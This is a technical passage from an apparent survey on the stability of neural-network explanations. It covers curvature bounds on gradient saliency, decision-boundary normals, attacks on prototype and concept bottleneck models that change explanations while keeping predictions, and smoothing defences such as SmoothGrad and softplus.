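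‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

Here d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs. The normalised gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times this length.

The second inequality applies to networks that use the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). As β grows, softplus bends more sharply at zero and approaches ReLU. The constant C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that p₀ lies within a small ball around p, that the part of the surface inside the ball is connected, and that the gradient there has length at least c, for some positive number c.

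The proof has four steps:

1. Differentiating the network twice shows that the size of the Hessian is at most β times a constant C̃. This constant is a sum of products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices.
2. Along the surface, the rate at which n turns is given by the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Since the gradient is at least c long, no principal curvature can exceed βC̃/c. This gives C = C̃/c.
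4. Adding up the turning along a path from p₀ to p gives at most the largest curvature times the length of the path, and the shortest path gives the tightest bound.

The exam example illustrates the theorem. A smooth version of the better of two marks is f(x) = x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is (s, 1 − s) with s = sigmoid(β(x₁ − x₂)), which matches the weights of the earlier self-explaining model with ε = 1/β. The surface of equal score has a rounded corner, and its curvature reaches a maximum of about 0.71β where the two marks are equal.

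With β = 100, the curvature there is 71, like that of a circle with a radius of 0.014. Two applicants with marks of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) have the same score and are 0.0028 apart. Under the theorem, their normalised gradients can differ by at most 0.200, and they differ by 0.198. With β = 10, the limit for the same pair is 0.020. As β approaches infinity, the sharp corner returns and the theorem no longer limits the difference. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing explanations with a small β.

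The theorem gives an upper limit, so it can prove that an explanation is stable but not that one is unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues infer large curvature from their attacks. If two nearly identical inputs have almost the same output but very different gradients, the surface is far from flat, because it either bends sharply between them or winds so much that the path along it is far longer than the straight line.

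The constant C is also far too large to be useful for a deep network. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound gives no information once βC · d(p, p₀) exceeds 2. If each of sixteen layers had a weight matrix of size 10, the products in C̃ would exceed 10¹⁶. The theorem shows what the instability depends on, but finding out how unstable a particular network is requires measuring it.

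Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the small perturbation that turns the gradient most while keeping the output nearly constant. They tested images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and used the gradient of the log-probability instead of the score. The normalised gradient changed by 0.61 on average for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which is a turn of about 35 degrees. It varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average change was 0.11, or about 6 degrees. Both networks used ReLU, so having corners doesn't by itself determine how far a network's gradient turns.

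Training ResNet-50 with a penalty called explicit curvature regularisation reduced the average change to 0.11. The penalty acts on the length of the gradient, so this result is only indirect evidence for the role of curvature. The same study also shows that the geometric account doesn't extend to explanations built from a transformer's attention weights, which the model uses to combine information from different parts of an image. Training at a higher learning rate made gradient explanations more stable but could make attention-based ones less stable.

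### When the boundary helps

Closeness to a decision boundary can even be an advantage. Wang and colleagues point out that in a linear classifier, the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it) explains the choice between two classes. In a deep network the boundary bends, so they take the normal at the boundary point x′ nearest to the input x and ask how well the ordinary gradient at x approximates it.

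Their answer requires the gradient to have a local Lipschitz constant of at most λ within a distance δ of x. If x′ is within that distance and n is the normal there, Wang and colleagues prove that

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

The proof takes one line because n is defined as the gradient of the score at x′, so the Lipschitz condition limits how much n can differ from the gradient at x. For a given λ, the approximation improves as the input gets closer to the boundary.

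Closeness to the boundary guarantees little unless λ is small. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x describes the network only within the linear region that contains x. If the nearest piece of boundary lies in another region, the gradient is perpendicular to an imaginary extension of a different piece. Wang and colleagues cite attacks on predictions as evidence that this is common. An attack that recomputes the gradient after each small step usually beats one that takes a single large step along the original gradient, which would not happen if the original gradient pointed straight at the boundary.

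### The normal with several classes

When a model has one score for each class, the boundary between classes A and B is the surface where f_A − f_B = 0, and its normal is ∇f_A − ∇f_B. The gradient of the predicted class's score alone is generally not normal to the boundary, even at the boundary itself. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between the predicted class's gradient and that of the closest competing class the binarized saliency map. It is the gradient version of the contrast θ_A − θ_B.

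The normal and the gradient of the predicted class's score can point in very different directions. In the two-class example with constant weights of (2, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 2) for B, the normal is (1.5, −1.5) everywhere, about 59 degrees from the gradient of A's score. Yet that gradient is the same at x and x′. The inequality of Wang and colleagues therefore limits how much the score gradient changes on the way to the boundary. It limits the distance to the true normal only if f is the model's only score or the difference between two scores. If the gradient of each class score has a Lipschitz constant of λ, the bound for the difference is 2λ‖x − x′‖.

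Etmann and colleagues also use the gradient difference to calculate how far away the boundary is. If x and its nearest boundary point lie in the same linear region, the distance is

(f_A(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_A(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖,

for whichever other class j makes this smallest. They note that real networks typically violate the condition, because the linear region ends before the boundary. The formula nevertheless correlated strongly with the distances they found by attacking their networks. This shows that a gradient can give a fair idea of how far away the boundary is. It does not show that the gradient points in the right direction, since the formula uses only the length of the difference.

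### Measured gaps

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the gradient at an input and the gradient of the same class's score at the nearest boundary point, which they treat as the normal. They used ResNet-50 networks with 1,500 ImageNet images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, in which each training image is replaced by the most harmful perturbed version within a fixed radius. An ℓ₂ radius limits the total length of the perturbation, and an ℓ∞ radius limits the change to any single pixel value. In the published version of the paper and its earlier preprint, Wang and colleagues report these averages:

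| Dataset and training | Gap between gradients | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ radius 3.0 | 0.41 | 2.617 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 2.25 | 2.058 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.949 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ radius 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.096 |

On ImageNet, the boundary was almost five times as far away after training with an ℓ₂ radius of 3.0, but the gap was about 20 times smaller. If the gradient changed at the same rate in every network, the gap would have been larger with the more distant boundary. Per unit of distance, the standard network's gradient changed roughly 100 times as much, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was more than 400-fold. The standard networks' gradients were poor guides to the boundary even though it was close to the inputs, as one would expect if the scores bend sharply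 over short distances.

These numbers are better evidence against nearness as the cause than for bending as the whole cause. The gap is the length of the difference between two raw gradients, and adversarial training tends to shorten gradients, so the gap could shrink even if the gradients turned just as far. Comparing normalised gradients would separate changes in length from changes in direction. The distances are also estimates, because finding the nearest boundary point exactly is computationally intractable for large networks. Wang and colleagues instead used the closest point that three attack methods found. On ImageNet, this search reached a different class for only 72% of the images with the standard network and 74% with the one trained at radius 3.0.

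Adversarial training doesn't improve every kind of stability. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. When they added random noise to the input, the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure. But these networks did worse on relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output scores, so lower is better. For the plain gradient, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on images of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the scores change less, which shrinks the number the measure divides by. The explanations could then be more stable when the input changes and still do worse on this measure.

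### Explanations taken from the boundary

Since the gradient at an input may not reflect the nearest boundary, Wang and colleagues also propose building explanations from the boundary directly. Their boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the nearest boundary point. Their boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses that point as the baseline. For each feature, it averages the gradient along the straight line from the boundary point to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. Each linear region is weighted by the length of the line inside it, so the result reflects several nearby pieces of the boundary.

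They judged the results by how well they highlighted the labelled object, using rectangles that people had drawn around the objects. One of their measures is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the rectangle:

| Explanation | Standard network | ℓ₂ radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
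| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The single boundary gradient was no better than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that one piece of the boundary is too little, because even a small network has many pieces close to any input. For the standard network, images whose gradient was closer to the boundary gradient tended to have more of their attribution inside the rectangle, with a correlation of 0.46. On two other measures of localisation, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07, so the link is not strong. These tests also assume that a good explanation highlights the object, so an accurate explanation of a network that recognises ships by the water around them would get a low score.

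Using the nearest boundary avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline. In one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, Integrated Gradients emphasised a different dog depending on whether the baseline image was black or white. The boundary-based version attributed the label "Labrador retriever" to the black dog. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that masked parts of the image, and its results supported this attribution.

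But boundary-based explanations can also change abruptly. For example, a classifier with the single score x₁² + x₂² and a threshold of 1 has a circular decision boundary of radius 1. Its gradient, (2x₁, 2x₂), changes slowly and is almost zero near the centre. Moving the input from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) moves the nearest boundary point from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the boundary gradient from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and boundary-based Integrated Gradients from about (−1, 0) to about (0, −1). These explanations are least stable at the centre, even though it is the point inside the circle farthest from the boundary, because a tiny change in the input there can move the nearest boundary point to another side of the circle.

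### What carries over to self-explaining networks

None of these experiments included an attack on a self-explaining network, but the geometry applies to one whose weights approximate a gradient. When h(x) = x, the better the robustness penalty works, the more closely the weights match the gradient as it changes direction.

There is a simple limit on how far the weights can escape. If θ is within a distance η of the gradient at two inputs, then

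‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≥ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ − 2η.

In the smooth exam example with β = 100, applicants with marks of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) have gradients that differ by 1.36. If each applicant's weights are within 0.07 of their gradient, the two sets of weights must differ by at least 1.22. A designer can't make the weights both stable and accurate here without changing the score function.

The smoothness assumption limits the bending if its constant is small. When θ equals the gradient and has a local Lipschitz constant of L, the Hessian can't stretch any step by more than a factor of L. The second step of the proof by Dombrowski and colleagues then implies that the curvature of the surface of equal score is at most L/‖∇f(x)‖. A small L therefore means nearly flat surfaces, except where the score hardly changes. Flat surfaces don't imply a small L, because the surfaces of g(wᵀx) are flat however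 fast the gradient changes in length. P3 restricts changes in both the gradient's length and its direction, while curvature concerns only direction, which gives the relative importance of the features. For a user who wants to know which features matter most, a change in direction is usually more misleading than a change in length.

With learned concepts, if the score depends on the input only through the concepts, and θ approximates the gradient of the score with respect to them, then θ turns where the surfaces of equal score bend in the space of concept values. The gradient with respect to the pixels is θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), which can also turn because the derivatives Jₕ of the encoder h change. A network with constant weights has flat surfaces in concept space and perfectly stable relevance scores, but its surfaces in pixel space can bend as sharply as the encoder allows. The saliency map can therefore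 be unstable, and the network as a whole far from linear, even when the relevance scores are stable.

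## Other self-explaining designs and the instability of their concepts

A network with stable relevance scores can still give unstable explanations, because small changes in the input may sharply change the concepts its encoder produces. Several other designs depend even more on such an encoder, since their weights are constant and only their concepts vary with the input.

### Which parts vary with the input

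A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with learned typical examples. An encoder e turns the input into a list of numbers, and the network measures its distance from k stored lists, the prototypes p₁ to pₖ. The class scores are f(x) = W d(x), where dⱼ(x) = ‖e(x) − pⱼ‖ is the distance to prototype j and W is a matrix of weights. Newer versions, which Baniecki and Biecek (2025) describe in *Birds look like cars*, match parts of an image to prototypes and use similarities instead of distances, but their class scores are still weighted sums.

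The prototypes and the weights W stay constant after training. By the triangle inequality, the distance from e(x) to any prototype can't change by more than e(x) moves, so a jump in the distances must come from the encoder. A display that shows only the nearest prototype can also change abruptly when two prototypes are almost equally near.

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A simple classifier then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the classifier is linear, the scores are f(x) = Wh(x) + b, where W and b are constant and only the concept values h(x) vary with the input. An abrupt change in the explanation must therefore come from the network that predicts the concepts, or from a display that rounds each value to "present" or "absent".

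B-cos networks instead use the pixels themselves as features and vary only the weights, so their scores are f(x) = W(x)x. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, group them with self-explaining networks as models with input-dependent coefficients, but note that B-cos networks constrain the coefficients through their architecture, while self-explaining networks rely on a penalty. In the most common version, a unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes |cos(x, w)| · wᵀx, so it responds fully only when the input points in the same direction as w. Multiplying the layers together gives W(x).

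Such weights describe how much each feature contributes to the score, not how the score would change if the feature changed. For a single unit with w = (1, 0) and the input (1, 1), the displayed weights are 0.71 and 0, which add up exactly to the score of 0.71. But raising the second feature to 1.1 lowers the score to 0.67, although that feature's weight is zero. The weights can also change abruptly for inputs close to zero, because the cosine depends only on direction. For example, the first weight is 1 at (0.001, 0) and 0 at (0, 0.001).

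Language models with built-in explanations use a similar sum. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It splits its last hidden state into concepts with labels, concepts without labels and a remainder ε. The score of a possible output token y is

f_y(x) = Σᵢ kᵢ(x) Kᵢ·W_y + Σⱼ uⱼ(x) Uⱼ·W_y + ε(x)·W_y.

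Here kᵢ(x) and uⱼ(x) are the activations of the labelled and unlabelled concepts, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the directions that represent those concepts, and W_y contains the output weights for the token. The directions and output weights are constant, so a jump can come only from the activations and the remainder. One possible source is the selection step, which keeps only the most active of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. If two concepts at the cut-off have activations of 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny change in the hidden state can reverse their order, so that one replaces the other in the explanation.

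The output need not change when this swap happens. Madsen and colleagues define ε as whatever the concepts leave unexplained, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and ε changes to offset the swap. The decomposition is exact, as they say, but it can still be unstable.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme design called Codebook Features, which restricts the model's internal representations to a discrete vocabulary of codes. An explanation made of these codes can only change in jumps. Researchers have tested the design mainly on small language models.

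| Design | Score | Constant after training | Varies with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | θ(x)ᵀh(x) | Only the aggregator | Concepts and weights |
| Prototype network | W d(x) | Prototypes, W | Distances |
| Concept bottleneck | Wh(x) + b | W, b | Concept values |
| B-cos network | W(x)x | The choice of pixels as features | Weights |
| Steerling-8B | Sum over concepts, plus remainder | Concept directions, output weights | Activations, remainder |

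### The missing condition on the concepts

The smoothness condition P3 limits how fast θ changes relative to h, but no condition limits how fast h changes relative to x. A model with constant weights satisfies P3 with L = 0 even if changing one pixel moves its concepts from one extreme to the other.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether this gap matters in practice. They used the original code to train a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST. For a given digit, they searched for a perturbed copy that kept its predicted class but had concept values close to those of a different digit. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this dataset, that is about ten times the limit Ghorbani and colleagues used on photographs. A person would probably notice the change but still recognise the digit.

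In Zheng and colleagues' main example, the network still classified the perturbed image as a 9, but the image's concept values h had moved close to those of a 2. The relevance scores θ hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected θ to shift towards its values for a 2, and they don't explain why it didn't. Part of the explanation may be that the class scores depend only on θ and h. If both had matched those of the 2, the network would have predicted a 2, and the search for the perturbation penalised any change of class.

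They then repeated the search across the test set. Normally, an image's concept values are much closer to those of the most similar image of the same digit than to those of any image of another digit. After the perturbation, the distance to an image of another digit was typically smaller than the normal distance to the nearest image of the same digit. The comparison is conservative because the search considered only 100 randomly chosen targets for each image, while the normal distances were minimums over the whole test set.

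The second experiment used a prototype network with 15 prototypes and constant weights. The perturbations were meant to move an image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards others, again without changing the prediction. One image of a 2 started at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the two prototypes for "2". After the perturbation, these distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still predicted "2", but a user would see this prediction explained mainly by the image's similarity to a 0.

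In four of the five examples shown, the nearest prototype after perturbation belonged to the wrong digit. Across the test set, perturbed images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest other digit. The prediction can stay the same because it depends on a weighted sum of all 15 distances, not just the smallest. With 15 distances and 10 class scores, the distances could change in at least five independent directions without affecting any score.

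### Why the stability ratio misses this failure

The 2018 stability ratio divides the change in θ by the change in h. For the prototype network, this ratio is zero for every image, including the 2 that seems to look like a 0.

When the weights do vary, dividing by the change in h makes the network look more stable the more its concepts change. Suppose one perturbation changes θ by 0.1 and h by 0.1, while another changes θ by 0.1 and h by 5. The ratios are 1 and 0.02, so the network appears 50 times as stable under the second perturbation, even though the explanation has changed far more. A search for the largest ratio also tends to avoid such perturbations, because the ratio is larger where the concepts barely change.

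A user sees both the concepts h(x) and their relevance scores θ(x), and needs both to be stable relative to the input. Also reporting ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ would have revealed the instability of the concepts, provided that they have a fixed scale.

In these experiments, the network did compute its prediction from the displayed concept values, so the explanations were not false. Those values had changed because the encoder wrongly gave a 9 the concepts of a 2.

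### Attacks on named concepts

Naming the concepts makes this kind of failure easier to recognise, because a user can check whether a bird really has a black wing, but it doesn't prevent the failure. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, perturbed images to remove concepts from a bottleneck model's explanation, add false ones, or do both, without changing the predicted class. They used 500 test images from each of three datasets: digits, photographs of birds, and X-rays of knees with arthritis.

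When the concept predictor and the classifier were trained together, attacks removed 67% of the targeted concepts for digits, 66% for birds and 62% for knees. (The knee concepts are severity values, so "removed" means that a value changed by more than 2.) Attacks on the bird images also added false concepts amounting to 33% of the original number, while 92% of the original concepts remained. For knees, a false report of bone spurs could lead to unnecessary treatment even if the overall disease grade is unchanged.

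These are worst cases. An ordinary attack that did not target the concepts removed only 4%, 1% and 0% of them. Training the concept predictor first and the classifier afterwards lowered the success rates of the targeted attacks somewhat, to 44%, 56% and 54%.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared concept bottlenecks with ordinary classifiers on generated images. They changed the images by adding noise to the generator's internal code or by switching concepts on and off before generation. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, the largest amount of noise flipped an average of 8.36 of 18 concepts but only 0.02% of the bottleneck's predictions.

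This looks like the failure Zheng and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence. The flips are changes in the generated image, as judged by separate concept classifiers, so an explanation that reported them could be correct. The bottleneck's own concept values are more relevant. They changed by an average of 0.48 with the smallest amount of noise and 1.93 with the largest, while the predictions hardly changed. A stable prediction is therefore little evidence that the concepts behind it are stable.

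Bird species resemble each other much more, and on them the same amount of noise flipped 4.10 of 15 concepts. It also flipped 93.2% of the bottleneck's predictions, compared with 92.6% of the ordinary classifier's. The bottleneck had slightly more flips in every test on birds, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under deliberate attacks, the bottleneck was more robust when the attack changed the generator's code and less robust when it changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts sensitivity instead of removing it. They tested only generated images and bottlenecks added to trained networks.

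### A defence that protects the prediction

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) examines attacks that instead change the concepts in order to change the predicted class. With a linear classifier, the smallest change in concept values needed is the distance to the decision boundary, which follows from Etmann and colleagues' formula with concepts in place of pixels. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger distance. The experiments used 15 bird species and 312 concepts.

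| Weight of the added term | Accuracy | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

The paper's abstract combines an increase to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but these numbers come from different settings. Accuracy falls by about two percentage points when the average is 14.30 and by more than ten when it reaches 4,250.

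The largest averages also can't be real distances. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of 312 values can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If even one bird needed a change of 4,250 to switch class, the network would have to assign every bird to the same species, which its 61.6% accuracy on 15 species rules out. The added term clearly had some effect on the classifier, but the table doesn't show how much harder an attack became.

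Even a perfect version of this defence would not fix the problem that Zheng and colleagues found, because it restricts the step from concepts to classes but not the step from pixels to concepts. It may even make the explanation easier to manipulate, since an attacker can move the concepts further before the prediction changes.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept's value may also contain information about the input beyond the concept's intended meaning, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation can give this concept's exact contribution to an output, but a reader will attribute all of that contribution to sports. Leakage can also make explanations seem less stable to the user, because the value of "sports" can change when only the information about gender in the input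 has changed.

Prototypes have a related problem, since an encoder may rate two images as similar when a person would not. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs, and the network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy while explaining its predictions by the birds' resemblance to cars. They also manipulated the training of a network that classifies skin lesions so that a hidden trigger changed its prediction from benign to malignant while the explanation stayed the same. That explanation would count as very stable by the usual measures, although it was no longer related to the reason for the prediction.

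Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage by penalising the information that concepts carry about the input while preserving the information they carry about the class. They applied two versions of the penalty to several kinds of concept bottleneck model and report less leakage, and more predictable results when a person corrects a concept.

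Accuracy often improved too. On a dataset of everyday objects, the better version raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to a black-box network's 86.6%. On birds, the same kind of model improved only from 70.8% to 72.7%, far below the black box's 91.9%. On animals, several models became slightly less accurate.

However, concepts that carry less information aren't necessarily more stable. A binary concept carries at most one bit of information about the input, but it jumps between 0 and 1 whenever the input crosses its threshold. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage and accuracy but not how much the concepts change between similar inputs.

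Madsen and colleagues use four measures to argue that language models become more interpretable as they grow. These cover whether the model detects the right concepts, whether labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through concepts, and whether each concept's direction points to related words. A model could do well on all four and still report different concepts for two sentences that differ only by a synonym.

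### Making the concepts themselves stable

Zheng and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is adversarial training of the encoder, so that it learns to produce the same concepts for an image and its most harmful perturbed copies. Sinha and colleagues tested this on concept bottlenecks, keeping the original concept labels for the perturbed images. They trained only the concept predictor for the first half of training, then the whole model for the second half.

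| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| With the schedule only | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| With adversarial training only | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| With both | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The percentages are the shares of targeted concepts that attacks removed. Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, but almost a quarter of the attacks on bird images still succeeded. The combination was not always best, since attacks that added false concepts to bird images succeeded more often against the model with both measures (23%) than against the one with adversarial training only (13%).

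*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports a similarly partial defense for ProtoPNet, a network that matches parts of an image to learned prototypes. An attack made the network find prototypes in the wrong places, such as a bird's head on its stomach. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by more than half but did not stop it entirely.

It is less clear how well this would work for a self-explaining network, whose learned concepts have no correct labels. Training would instead have to keep h(x′) close to h(x). The easiest way to do that is to make the concepts nearly constant, so the reconstruction and classification losses would have to be strong enough to keep the concepts informative.

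The second repair is to add a local Lipschitz condition on h, with some constant K. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Sridhar tested this. Sridhar assumes such a condition to prove that a large change in the concepts requires a large change in the pixels, but does not measure or restrict the constant. The condition would also need a limit on L. Otherwise the network could lower K without changing any prediction, by shrinking its concept values and enlarging its relevance scores to match, which raises L.

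Choosing K is hard because small details can matter. Suppose that closing the top of a handwritten 4 to make a 9 changes five pixels from 0 to 1, which is a change of length √5, or about 2.2. If a concept such as "closed loop" should then rise by 1, K must be at least 0.45. But a perturbation of 0.3 in each of the 784 pixels has a length of 8.4, so the same K would allow the concept to change by almost 3.8. Any K small enough to rule out the attacks of Zheng and colleagues would probably also prevent the concept from rising by 1 when the loop closes.

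## Smoothing the model or the explanation, and what it costs

A designer who wants fewer abrupt changes can smooth the explanation alone, which works on an existing model and leaves its predictions unchanged. Training a smoother model instead takes more work and can reduce accuracy, but the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions.

### Smoothing only the explanation

The best-known method comes from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). It makes N noisy copies of an input, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results:

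(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where the εᵢ are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. At the corner of |x|, about half the copies land on each side, so slopes of −1 and 1 mostly cancel. With σ = 0.1, the expected average is −0.008 at x = −0.001 and 0.008 at x = 0.001, instead of −1 and 1.

More generally, if the score has a Lipschitz constant of K, the expected average has one of at most about 0.8K/σ, however many features there are, because neighbouring inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. This limit applies to the expected average, but a user sees an estimate from N copies. With 50 copies at the corner, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so two runs on the same input can easily differ by more than the expected averages at the two neighbouring points do. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 10,000 copies.

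Dombrowski and colleagues avoid sampling by replacing each ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction. They find that a softplus β of around 1 works well. Each explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

For a single neuron, the two methods are closely related. If g(x) = ReLU(wᵀx), and g_β is the same neuron with softplus in place of ReLU, then

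E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x),

where the noise has the density β/(e^{βε/2} + e^{−βε/2})². This is the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. The gradient of the neuron is w when wᵀx is positive and zero otherwise, so its average is w times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the positive side. With logistic noise, that probability is a sigmoid function of wᵀx, and a sigmoid is the slope of softplus. The division by ‖w‖ appears because large weights amplify the noise. Strictly, the proof needs the noise in the direction of w to be logistic, and adding independent logistic noise to each feature achieves this only approximately.

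The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues report that the two methods produce similar-looking maps there too. Lowering β also largely undid their manipulations, moving the map of a manipulated image back towards that of the original. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. They also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and targets the smoothed explanation directly. The resulting maps resembled the attacker's target much less than without smoothing, and the two methods were about equally robust.

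A designer could average the relevance scores of a self-explaining network over noisy inputs in the same way, but the explanation would no longer add up to the network's score. In the exam model with ε = 0.01, an applicant with marks of 0.52 and 0.48 has weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and a score of 0.519. Averaging with σ = 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.61 and 0.39, and the weighted marks then add up to 0.504 instead of 0.519. Smoothing the weights also does not prevent the jump when the display switches from one class to another.

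### Training a smoother model

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, smooth the network itself. They start from the fact that the gradient can change along a path by at most the path's length times the largest size of the Hessian on it. Unlike the earlier curvature bound, this holds even if the score changes along the path. The weights and the activation function limit the size of the Hessian, as in the proof of the earlier bound, but this version covers any activation function with bounded first and second derivatives. For softplus, the largest second derivative is β/4.

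This suggests three changes to training. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every training step. Softplus with a small β replaces ReLU. A penalty on the squared size of the Hessian directly reduces bending at the training examples. Computing the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its size by measuring how the slope in one random direction changes with the input. Using a single direction gave an average error of only 6%.

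A small β does not by itself guarantee a smooth network, because larger weights can cancel its effect. A network with β = 10 can be converted into one with β = 1 that computes exactly the same function by multiplying the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10. Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch did not compensate in this way.

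They tested the changes on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the test images. The last column gives the average correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise.

| Weight decay | Activation | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 86.1% | 0.62 |
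| 0.01 | ReLU | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.4% | 0.67 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Stronger weight decay increased stability further but lowered accuracy. Adding the Hessian penalty to moderate weight decay and softplus with β = 10 raised the correlation to 0.73. The same combination raised it from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which was already stable. A strong Hessian penalty also lowered accuracy.

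These tests used random noise, so they provide little evidence about the worst case. The maps also show the absolute value of each derivative, so they don't change when a pixel's influence flips from −1 to 1, as at the corner of |x|.

Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant of the score. In *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues compared networks with a constant of at most 1 with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. They trained five networks of each kind on CIFAR-10, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the five explanations of the same image. They wanted two networks to give similar explanations if both classified the image correctly, and different ones if only one did. Their consistency score is 1 if a threshold on the distance between explanations separates these cases perfectly, and 0 if no threshold separates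 them at all.

| Explanation | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The gains are large for gradient methods, but they concern agreement between retrained networks, not between neighbouring inputs. Part of the improvement may also come from a difference in architecture, since the 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers. However, both kinds of network reached about 78% accuracy.

 

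A limit on how fast the score can change doesn't prevent jumps in the gradient, as |x| shows, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't matter much on its own. Dividing all of a network's scores by a large enough number makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predicted class or the relative importance of any feature.

### What a smooth score guarantees

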